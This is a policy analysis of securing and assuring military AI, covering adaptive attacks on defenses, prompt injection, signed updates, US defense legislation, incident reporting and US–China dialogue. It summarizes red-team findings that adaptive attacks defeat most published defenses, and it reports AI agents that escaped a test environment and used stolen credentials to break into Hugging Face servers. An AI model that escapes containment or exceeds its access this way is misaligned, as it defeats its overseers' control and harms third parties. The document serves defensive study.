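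Developers can make a model more resistant to known deceptions by including them in the training data. The committee found that such defenses fail against novel attacks and often reduce performance on ordinary inputs. Security engineers therefore prefer limits enforced outside the model, as in runtime assurance. For example, the frigate's combat system could act on a "military" label only if a second type of sensor supports it.

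That rule would prevent some mistaken attacks on airliners, but it would not help against an enemy aircraft that has obtained an "airliner" label. A stricter rule for airliners would soon give the crew too many contacts to check.

The combat system also needs a safe fallback for when the model can no longer be trusted. For the classifier, this might mean marking contacts "unknown" and leaving them to the crew. An enemy who learns what triggers the fallback can cause it deliberately, so that the crew loses the classifier at the start of a raid. The fallback's safety therefore depends on how well the crew can work without the AI, which the navy has to keep practicing.

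### Hostile instructions in retrieved text

Unlike radar classifiers, language models receive both instructions and data as text, and they cannot reliably tell the two apart. An adversary can exploit this weakness through prompt injection, for example by publishing a web page containing instructions addressed to a headquarters assistant that collects foreign news reports.

The consequences depend on what the assistant is allowed to do. Under the principle of least privilege, engineers give each program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarizes reports needs to read them, but it does not need to send messages, delete files or open the system that transmits orders. This principle is harder to apply to agentic systems, which are useful largely because they can act unsupervised. The US Army's Project Griffin, for instance, aims to build agents that read feeds from network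 sensors and automatically act against intruders. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official worries about vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network, because an adversary's attack on them would leave the Army more exposed than before.

Developers have also built many defenses that filter out hostile instructions or train the model to ignore them. They usually test these defenses against a fixed list of known attacks, and the defenses often do well. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that such tests leave out an attacker's ability to read each response and revise the next attempt.

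*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defenses were meant to stop hostile instructions in data, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's restrictions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defenses let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The researchers also held an online competition with over 500 participants, and people defeated the defenses in every scenario.

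Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to test whether the defenses could be relied on at all, not measure how much computing it would take to break them. An enemy trying to get into a classified network would usually have less information and fewer attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes a more constrained attacker, who can alter web pages but not the agent or its defense and gets at most 10 rounds of feedback. It also covers attackers who prepare their pages against a different agent and never query the target. This is closer to the military situation, since an adversary could rehearse on a commercial agent.

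The experiments are strong evidence against relying on a model to defend itself, but they do not weaken the argument for least privilege. An assistant with no connection to the order system cannot send an order, however cleverly an attacker words the request. It can still write a false summary, however, and a staff officer with full authority may believe it.

### Altered updates

An attacker who can alter an update can reach every ship that installs it. Engineers therefore have the supplier sign each update with a secret key, and the ship's computer rejects any file that was not signed with that key or has changed since.

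A signed update can still contain a faulty model, either because the supplier missed the fault or because an intruder altered the model before it was signed. A navy can limit the damage by installing an update on one ship first and keeping the previous version ready on the others. Installing updates this way takes time, and the Pentagon wants to deploy models faster. Courtney reports that a January 2026 memorandum from Secretary Hegseth calls for deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, while the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks.

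AI also writes some of the updates now. The Pentagon's September instruction requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, and requires developers to treat all AI-generated code as unverified. The rule keeps somebody accountable, but reviewers can miss well-hidden flaws, particularly if the volume of code grows faster than the number of reviewers.

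Logging supports all of these measures. If the system records every input, output, action and version change where an intruder cannot edit them, investigators can work out what happened and which other units are at risk. Logs do not prevent anything by themselves, and if a ship has poor communications, people ashore might not be able to read them until much later.

### Official guidance since 2023

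The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US cybersecurity agency CISA led the first major international guidelines on secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed in November 2023. The guidelines were voluntary, applied to AI in general, and covered design, development, deployment and operation. The agencies asked developers to take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to their customers. In January 2025, Britain issued a voluntary code of practice that added the secure disposal of models and data at the end of a system's life. In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued more detailed advice on protecting data, including the use of provenance records and digital signatures.

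The Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the department's existing cyber risk management process for use with AI systems. Congress then made some security measures mandatory in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025.

Section 1512 of the act (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy for securing AI throughout its life cycle. The policy must address most of the threats described above, including tampered models, malicious model files, prompt injection and attacks through suppliers. The department also had to review its own practices and report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The law does not require it to publish the report, so the findings may never become public.

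AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to write a security framework and change its procurement rules so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host its AI must follow it. The framework covers insider threats, poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which should have protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used in weapons or for command and control. The rules protect a model's parameters, its training data and the software that evaluates whether the model is trustworthy. Protecting the evaluation software is sensible because someone who steals the tests can build a model that passes them.

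Two things may weaken the framework in practice. First, the department has to weigh better security against slower AI development and deployment. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that it will give security enough weight, since Hegseth's January memorandum puts speed first, and they urge Congress to examine the department's reasoning. Second, the framework must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, through which the department checks its contractors' defenses. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* reports that the Pentagon halted the program's next phase, probably in part because companies were struggling to meet the existing standards. Contractors that cannot yet protect ordinary files to the required standard are unlikely to protect a model from a foreign intelligence service. Harper (2026),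 in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that officials were still reviewing industry's suggestions for reform in September 2026.

Courtney also sees a gap between the security rules and the tests. Because the two are separate, a system could pass its operational evaluation and still be easy to attack. This is somewhat overstated, since the Pentagon's manual has testers attack the AI in survivability tests. But Courtney wants such attacks to come earlier, as a condition for passing the test of the model alone. That would be an improvement, because a developer can retrain a weak model much more easily before engineers have built it into a ship.

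### Who may change a fielded system

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also directed national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

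The rule followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz recount that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The rule gives the government control of a deployed system, but Nguyen argues that it leaves open who decides which uses are lawful.

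Security engineers have their own reasons to favor a rule that bars vendors from switching off or altering a model remotely. Anyone who stole the vendor's credentials or blackmailed one of its employees could use the same access. A commander also cannot plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw halfway through it.

Vendors use the same access to correct faults, so requiring approval for each change can delay repairs. Suppose a company discovers that its model, which a headquarters uses to summarize intelligence, sometimes reports old troop movements as new. It might correct the fault for its commercial customers within hours, but an official has to understand the fault and approve the change before the headquarters receives it. If this takes as long as an ordinary authorization, staff could spend months, perhaps including the weeks of a crisis, relying on a model that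 its maker knows to be faulty. If officials approve every change automatically, the rule provides no protection.

The memorandum does not define a material modification, so it is unclear whether a vendor may tighten a safety filter without approval. The phrase about approval may also apply only to modifications, in which case a vendor could not hold an off switch even with the government's consent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, even if the contract forbids it from having that capability. The government could remove the capability by running its own copy, but it would then need staff to maintain the copy, and the model could be stolen from one more place. For adversaries, the rule can only be an aspiration, because no contract binds them and they can degrade a system by jamming its sensors.

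A sensible design could reduce the tension considerably. The ship or headquarters would install only updates signed by both the vendor, to confirm their origin, and the government, to confirm approval. Officials could agree in advance to approve within hours any change that only restricts the system, such as removing a permission or returning to an earlier approved version. Changes that add abilities would go through the full tests. The commander would keep an off switch throughout, in line with the memorandum's requirement that systems be controllable.

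Such an arrangement would still need someone responsible for acting on the vendor's warning. The White House's definition of "AI incident response" includes repairing malfunctions, but the public text of the memorandum does not assign the task to anyone. The threat of termination could also make a vendor slower to intervene when it sees a fault. Contracts will have to settle these points, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) advises AI companies to expect new terms.

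### Whether design can contain an attack

In 2025 guidance that Courtney cites, the US standards institute acknowledged that attacks on AI are more numerous and powerful than the available defenses. The security engineers' case therefore rests mostly on containment, and the main disagreement is over how much containment can achieve.

Containment works best where the harm requires an action that a simple mechanism can block. A drone with a corrupted model cannot leave its assigned area if a separate program that the model cannot alter enforces the boundary. Containment is much weaker when the system only gives advice. An assistant under an enemy's influence could stay within all of its permissions and still falsely report that a rival's exercise is cover for an attack. The harm would then come from the commander's decision, which no one wants to block. Some uses also need permissions that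 engineers would like to remove. An agent that has to stop an intruder within seconds cannot wait for a human to approve each step.

Little public evidence shows whether attacks on military AI would work in the field. Most experiments, including those on poisoning and adaptive attacks, measure only whether an attacker can compromise a model. DARPA has tried to bring this research closer to battlefield conditions. Its GARD program, which ended in 2024, produced open tools for attacking models and comparing their defenses. A successor, SABER, began in 2025 and aims to build a red team that can attack AI in ground and air vehicles under operational conditions. It should show whether attacks that work on benchmarks also work through real sensors, in bad weather and against an alert crew.

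A more direct trial would start by giving the red team control of the model. The National Academies committee suggests a modest version, in which testers make a model fail through a simulated backdoor and check whether the monitor detects the failure. A fuller trial would measure how often the attackers cause serious harm despite the external limits, how long operators take to detect them, and whether the unit can complete its mission in fallback mode. It would also compare the restricted system with an unrestricted one to measure how much usefulness the restrictions remove. The sample-size formula would help little in interpreting the results, because a clean record against one red team is weak evidence of how the system would perform against a more skillful one.

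Researchers would have to test systems that give advice by running staff exercises in which some of the AI assistants are secretly compromised. If the staff using compromised assistants made much worse decisions than the others, tighter permissions would not solve the problem, and the authority would have to consider keeping such assistants out of decisions where a false report could start a war.

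## The case for sharing information among developers, testers and users

Advocates of information sharing think that many failures of assurance begin when knowledge doesn't reach the people who could use it. For example, if a staff exercise showed that a compromised assistant could mislead a headquarters, the company that made the model and every other headquarters using it would need to know, but the testers might report only to the office that paid for the exercise.

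In the frigate example, the developer might know that the training data include few turning airliners. The testers know that the classifier often mislabels airliners in tight turns, but they accepted the fault because it seldom came up in their trials. The crew know that airliners near their new station turn tightly all day to avoid closed airspace, but they do not know that the classifier often mislabels airliners in such turns. Any one of these facts alone gives the navy little reason to act, but if it put them together, it could retrain the model or keep it out of the area.

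### What vendors disclose

Developers pass information to the government mainly because contracts require it. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that contracts oblige suppliers to describe their design techniques and engineering practices, including which parts of a system use AI that is hard to assure or maintain. This would help prevent "hidden AI", meaning AI that users and testers do not know is in the system. For example, a radar supplier might replace a hand-written filter with a learned one that removes clutter before the tracks reach the classifier. Testers who did not know this would test the filter as conventional software, and might see no reason to retest the classifier after the supplier retrained the filter.

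Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows how dangerous an undisclosed function can be, although the software was not AI. Boeing added a program that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the program on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. They left some of the most important symptoms out of their written report, and the airline put the aircraft back into service.

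Asking a supplier whether its product contains AI may not be enough, because companies define the term differently. CNAS would rather identify systems by the characteristics that make them hard to test than rely on a common definition or on vendors' own reports. A contract could require the supplier to say whether any component's behavior depends on values learned from data, and whether the supplier can change those values after delivery.

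The government also needs the legal right to use what it receives. Under US defense procurement rules, that right depends largely on who paid for the development. The government can generally use and share technical data as it likes if it funded all of the work, but its rights are much narrower if the company did. Commercial software usually comes with the vendor's ordinary license. Companies built the leading language models with private money, so the Pentagon has no automatic claim to their training records or internal test results. Even a broad right to data is of little use if the contract does not require the vendor to deliver it.

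Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would require more disclosure from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access a model's parameters and describe past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

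The seven days would start only once a company had found the problem to be material, so it could investigate for months without missing the deadline. The threshold would also exclude many small suppliers, perhaps including the maker of the frigate's classifier.

### Government access before release

Commercial models reach the public and the armed forces at nearly the same time, so military testers have little time to examine them. An executive order of June 2, 2026, could give the government earlier access. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that access could begin up to 30 days before release.

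The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days. If government evaluators shared their access and findings immediately, military testers could have up to 60 days instead of 30. The developer could also correct some faults before anyone depended on the model. But an assessment of cyber capabilities mainly covers how a model could help a hacker. It would not show whether the model presents old troop movements as new, so military testers would have to add their own tests.

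In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers doubted that voluntary sharing between AI companies and the government would be enough, because companies would find transparency increasingly costly. They proposed that officials prepare a plan for mandatory sharing in case the voluntary approach failed. The new arrangement may already be less voluntary than it looks. Lawfare reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

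In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the June order and the subsequent presidential memorandum as a turn toward caution. Such pressure may give evaluators access, but a company that fears losing its release date has less reason to disclose problems voluntarily. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the value of a completed assessment.

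### Reports from operators

Once a system is in service, its operators see failures that neither the developer nor the testers expected. Their most useful reports are often about near misses. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

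The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national system for reporting safety problems in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA began to receive and analyze the reports in 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes the names before anyone else sees a report. Crews can report anything they consider unsafe, whether or not it caused harm. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA's analysts alert whoever can correct a hazard. They also publish a newsletter and a searchable database, which give people a reason to keep reporting.

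Combining reports can reveal a pattern that no single crew would notice. Suppose 20 frigates carry the classifier and each encounters a particular error once every two years on average. If the errors occur independently, a given ship has only a 9% chance of seeing the error twice in a year, so most crews will take it for an isolated glitch. The whole fleet, however, will see it about ten times a year. Analysts are almost certain to receive at least two reports within the year if crews report every case, but the chance falls to 59% if crews report only one case in five. Protecting the people who report errors therefore also helps analysts find faults sooner.

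Reports about AI need more technical detail than most reports from pilots, so analysts also need the system's logs. For an agentic system, these should include the contents of its memory. Otherwise analysts may be unable to tell whether the agent made an ordinary mistake or followed a hostile instruction on a web page.

Operators also cannot report errors that they do not notice. Automation bias makes a staff officer more likely to believe a false summary and therefore not report it. Airlines partly address the same problem by analyzing recordings of routine flights for events that no pilot reported. A navy can catch unreported classifier errors with the later checks on contacts that it also needs for detecting drift. There may be no such check for a headquarters assistant's assessment of a rival's intentions.

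Units also need to know what to do while they wait for an explanation. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026), who works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and recommends a short-term containment plan for every system before deployment. For the frigate, the plan might let the crew use the classifier only within 80 kilometers, or require them to switch it off. Brennen also recommends deciding in advance, as a matter of policy, who makes decisions during an incident and how staff preserve the affected data. If an attacker may be involved, somebody has to choose between blocking the attack and watching it to learn more.

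### The incident program before Congress

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a proposal, drafted by its technology subcommittee in May 2026, for a department-wide program to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would be an event in which an AI system does at least one of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
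- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, in real use or realistic trials
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

The last of these covers near misses. An example would be the frigate's classifier labeling an airliner as military and the crew realizing the mistake before firing. A vulnerability would be a weakness that someone could exploit or a systemic problem, even if it had not yet led to an incident.

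The secretary of defense would appoint an official to receive reports, look for trends and issue alerts. The official would decide whether each problem needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For department-wide problems, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective action plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued. The program would also need a way to obtain logs and model information quickly. Congress would receive an annual unclassified report from 2027 to 2031, possibly with a classified annex.

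The proposal borrows much from aviation, including its emphasis on reporting without punishment, but it would not create a neutral body like NASA's. The official would work for the secretary and could coordinate restrictions on deployment, so a unit that valued a flawed system might hesitate to report it. An outside analyst without that power might receive franker reports, but the Pentagon would need another way to ensure that someone acted on them. The text also requires "prompt" reporting without setting a deadline. It calls for sharing lessons only "as appropriate", so the official could tell the reporting unit nothing.

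Protection for contractors is limited. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that the draft forbids adverse contract action only "on the basis of that report alone". The Pentagon could still penalize a supplier if it had other evidence of the fault. The clause also restrains only the department, so it would not stop a company from punishing an employee for a report. Existing law protects defense contractors' employees who disclose problems such as gross mismanagement of a contract or a substantial danger to public safety, but not every near miss would qualify.

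The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House passed it 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026), a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran.

Both chambers released new versions on December 8, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate still appeared to be on different paths because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open. The incident program will become law only if both chambers pass a common text that includes it and the president signs it.

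### In-Q-Tel's 169 incidents

In 2021, In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI analyzed 169 publicly reported AI incidents since 1988. Brennen reports that 95% were unintentional, meaning no attacker was involved. That leaves about eight attacks. The unintentional incidents included data drift, user error, discrimination and decisions that a system had no authority to make.

The sample supports the House proposal's definition, which does not require an attacker. A program that collected only cyberattacks would have missed about 161 of these 169 cases. The sample also shows that ordinary failures are common enough to deserve attention, since journalists found so many without access to anyone's logs.

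The sample cannot show how often AI systems fail, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or for how long. It is also a poor guide to the share of failures that attackers cause. A chatbot that insults customers makes news immediately, while a successful attacker tries to remain unnoticed and the victim may prefer to say nothing. Suppose the media reported 10% of unintentional incidents but only 1% of attacks. The 161 unintentional cases would then represent 1,610 incidents and the eight attacks would represent 800, so attacks would account for a third of all incidents instead of 5%.

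Military systems probably face a higher share of attacks, because their enemies have the money and motive to carry them out. The sample also ends before the wide use of language models made prompt injection a common concern.

Later collections of incidents are larger. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts more than 200 incidents into six ways the harm came about, which is more useful to engineers than a division by intent. But these collections have a similar weakness. CSET had noted in an earlier paper on incident reporting that the few independent databases rely mainly on press and other public reports.

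Some military failures appear in these collections. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) describes a collision between drone boats of two different makes, and another accident in which a support boat capsized and its captain was thrown into the water. Engineers on another program would learn more from the software versions and control logs, which news reports rarely contain.

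### Sharing among agencies and allies

Agencies and allies can also share test data. In the earlier example, a navy's classifier correctly labeled all 40 recordings of an enemy aircraft, but its error rate could still be as high as 7.2%. If two allies each contributed 40 more independent recordings and the classifier labeled those correctly too, that upper bound would fall to 2.5%. Recordings from other seas would be especially valuable, provided the allies' radars produced comparable data.

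A test set is no longer withheld once several countries give it to their developers. Allies can avoid this by exchanging models instead of data. Each country runs its partners' models on its own secret recordings and returns only the scores, which also protects the recordings. The partners would still have to limit the number of attempts so that developers could not use the scores to fit a model to the hidden data.

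In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States held a drone trial in England under their AUKUS security partnership. They retrained target-detection models during flights and exchanged models with one another. The trial showed that such an exchange was technically possible. To rely on a borrowed model in service, a force would also need information about the conditions in which the model works, its known errors and the history of its data.

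Forces could save even more time by accepting each other's test results. The House proposal would let Pentagon offices reuse the evidence behind earlier security authorizations, and would establish a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status. An office could then check whether an earlier test covered the version it planned to use, though it would still have to find out whether the test conditions matched its own.

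Recognition between countries also depends on trust in the other side's testers. European regulators had accepted much of the American certification of the 737 MAX, but after the aircraft's second crash, in 2019, they did their own review before letting it fly again.

CNAS recommends that the Pentagon also provide testers and contractors with common simulation tools, including models of the threats they face. This would avoid duplicated work and make results easier to compare. But a mistake in one shared model of enemy jamming could mislead every program at once, so some testers should keep independent tools for checking the common ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text released on December 8, takes a smaller step by including a central repository for testing. In the May draft, this repository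 was a directory of test facilities available to programs and did not include test results.

### Reasons for withholding information

People often have good reasons to withhold such information, most obviously military secrecy. An enemy who obtained a report that the classifier fails under a certain kind of jamming would know which jamming to use, and might work out how the navy learned of the failure. Advocates of sharing reply that analysts can often separate the lesson from its source. They could warn every ship to distrust labels at long range without explaining why, and give the details only to engineers with the right clearance. But crews who do not know the reason for a warning may ignore it or stop using the system altogether.

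Vendors worry that disclosure will expose trade secrets. Government testers can often work without seeing the most valuable secrets, for instance by querying a model on the company's servers under a confidentiality agreement. But some questions, such as whether the training data contained a poisoned document, require access that companies are reluctant to give. Wiley Rein expects that broad reporting rules could make contractors more hesitant to show unfinished models to the government. That would be a serious loss, because faults are cheapest to correct before a model is finished.

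Liability can also discourage sharing. An honest report can become evidence in a lawsuit or contract dispute, so a company's lawyers may advise silence. Aviation addresses this by protecting prompt reports of unintentional errors while leaving crimes and accidents to other investigators. This works less well for AI suppliers, since the government may reasonably refuse to pay for a defective product no matter who reported the defect. A workable compromise would protect suppliers from extra penalties for faults they promptly disclose but still require them to repair those faults.

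The last worry is that a list of weaknesses could help attackers. Software companies usually handle this by asking researchers to report a flaw privately and publish it only after the company has had time to fix it. Advocates of sharing add that capable attackers will find many flaws anyway, and that secrecy mostly keeps defenders from learning about them. This reply is weaker for AI than for ordinary software, because developers may have no reliable fix for a learned weakness and an attack on one model may work on others. A central database of unrepaired faults would attract foreign spies, so its owners should restrict access to the technical details even if they distribute the warnings widely.

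### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how people can disagree about which information is confidential and which can legitimately be disclosed. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) traces the dispute to an incident that the company revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

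OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports on October 2 that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not give further details of what the three had done.

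The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

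The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that invites an evaluator in can still have legitimate rules about which documents its staff may send, but it can also use those rules to remove people whose candor is inconvenient. Either way, employees elsewhere may conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky. Outside evaluators such as METR, which also reviewed Anthropic's risk report that month, depend on what insiders are willing to tell them.

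The Pentagon has a direct interest in the problem because OpenAI, among other companies, agreed in May to provide AI for its classified networks. The Pentagon could use its contracts to specify which employees may speak to government testers and outside evaluators, what they may share without asking, and who outside the product team will decide doubtful cases within a day or two. An engineer who noticed a fault during a crisis would then not have to choose between waiting for the company's lawyers and risking dismissal.

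## The case for sharing information between rival states

In a military crisis, a rival state may have the greatest need to know about a fault. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometers inside Pakistan. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. The missile killed nobody and Pakistan did not retaliate, but Pakistani officials complained that India had not told them immediately.

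AI had no known part in that accident, but advocates of sharing information between rivals think AI will make such accidents more common and harder to explain. If the frigate's classifier mislabels a patrol aircraft and the crew shoots it down, both governments benefit when the other side recognizes that it was a mistake. The other side is more likely to do so if it already knows how the navy tests such software, and if an officer it can identify calls within minutes to report a failure. Such steps, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, make rivals less likely to misread each other and do not require either side to give up weapons.

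### How a malfunction becomes a crisis

Sisson, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, proposed a model of such crises in late 2025. Three other members of a track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing responded to it. In track 2 dialogues, experts meet without negotiating for their governments.

In Sisson's model, an AI-powered military crisis has four phases. In the initiation phase, a system fails, or a government uses it in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. The system then does something (action), which kills people or damages property, military forces or the environment (effect), and the harmed state reacts (response). The response may also involve AI, so it can begin another crisis.

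Technical failures include model errors, whether or not engineers can identify them, and natural distortion of a signal, for instance by conditions in space. In government uses, a state disrupts or destroys something's function, whether intentionally, by accident or through an unauthorized act.

These causes need different remedies. Better tests can make technical failures rarer, but they will not stop a government from deliberately blinding a satellite. But the harmed state has to infer the cause, and sometimes both kinds are present. If the patrol aircraft was jamming the frigate's radar when the classifier failed, one government's deliberate disruption caused the other's technical failure. The first explanation may also be wrong. India first blamed a malfunction for the missile launch, then dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedures.

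States cannot address every possible cause at once. They would normally rank the causes by probability and seriousness, but Sisson notes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. States could instead count the scenarios they can foresee for each type of system, or begin with the systems closest to service. Sisson sees no reason to trust one method over the others.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

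Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, responded with a list of practical measures. China and the United States would draw up a common taxonomy of failures and incidents, so that both meant the same thing by terms such as "accidental disruption". They would also exchange their principles and documented processes for testing AI used in surveillance, command and weapons, but not the code. The frigate's navy could disclose that it tests classifiers on withheld data and repeats the tests after every update, without revealing which flight profile fools the classifier.

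Each country would notify the other of peacetime exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. In routine encounters, such as aircraft intercepts, both would require a person to authorize any use of weapons. They would also agree on a standard procedure for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects.

Kahl wants rival states to protect their communication channels from fakes by promising not to simulate official communications with AI and by agreeing on ways to verify voices and text. Otherwise a third party could forge an admission of attack, or an officer might dismiss a genuine warning as a forgery. Kahl also wants them to pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control.

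Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, focused on how to record failures. Engineers would log the nature and impact of errors they understand, such as bad data or a disconnected sensor. For errors they do not understand, they would write regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differed sharply from what people expected. Over time, these records could help distinguish a model's limitations from outside causes of failure. Rival states would probably share only categories and summaries from the logs, and give more detail after a particular incident.

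Sun also proposed notice before states deploy AI systems, reports after operations, joint crisis simulations and a list of forbidden uses. Sun doubts that declaring human control is enough, since the human often gives only formal approval.

Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, was less optimistic about starting with technical measures. Xiao sees the US–China competition over AI as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and considers rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward. Brookings (2026), however, attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". The dialogue's record supports that view, since CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counts 14 rounds since October 2019, a period of trade disputes and military tension. But experts can keep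 talking without their armed forces disclosing anything. Xiao also recommends beginning with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and best practices, which narrows the disagreement.

A permanent body could carry out many of these proposals. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends one that would develop common definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents after they occur. Its subgroups would include technical officials and industry representatives.

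### Model practices for testing military AI

Experts from rival countries have already agreed on much of what good testing involves. CNAS describes another track 2 dialogue in which American, Indian, European and Chinese experts spent nearly two years drafting common practices. They completed the document, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV*, in December 2024, with 22 recommendations.

The experts' design-stage advice on planning, realistic data and simulation largely matches the American and British guidance. Testers should also determine whether operators can supervise the system under operational conditions. For generative AI in weapon control and critical decision support, the experts say developers must keep errors within "negligible limits" and specify those limits, but they give no figures.

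At deployment, testers examine the whole system together with the older equipment it connects to. They identify errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command and control, and plan how to prevent, detect and correct them. Red teams attack the assumptions behind the design. A force has to look for new hazards before it moves a system to a new operational context, such as when a frigate leaves the North Sea for the Persian Gulf. The experts also urge special care with systems that keep learning in service.

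The experts suggest that governments and international agencies consider common standards for investigating serious incidents. These could specify which incidents require an investigation, whether it may extend beyond one country's jurisdiction, what classified information investigators can see and how much they disclose. After the missile accident, Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India conducted its own. With an agreed standard, Pakistan might still not have obtained a joint investigation, but it could have known beforehand what information to expect.

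The experts also want states to publish parts of their approach to testing, as far as national security allows:

- standards for documenting systems, and policy and doctrine for designing them
- the criteria that determine how rigorously they test safety-critical components
- the criteria for judging how severe an accident could be
- standards for legal reviews
- procedures for including AI in wider assessments of risk

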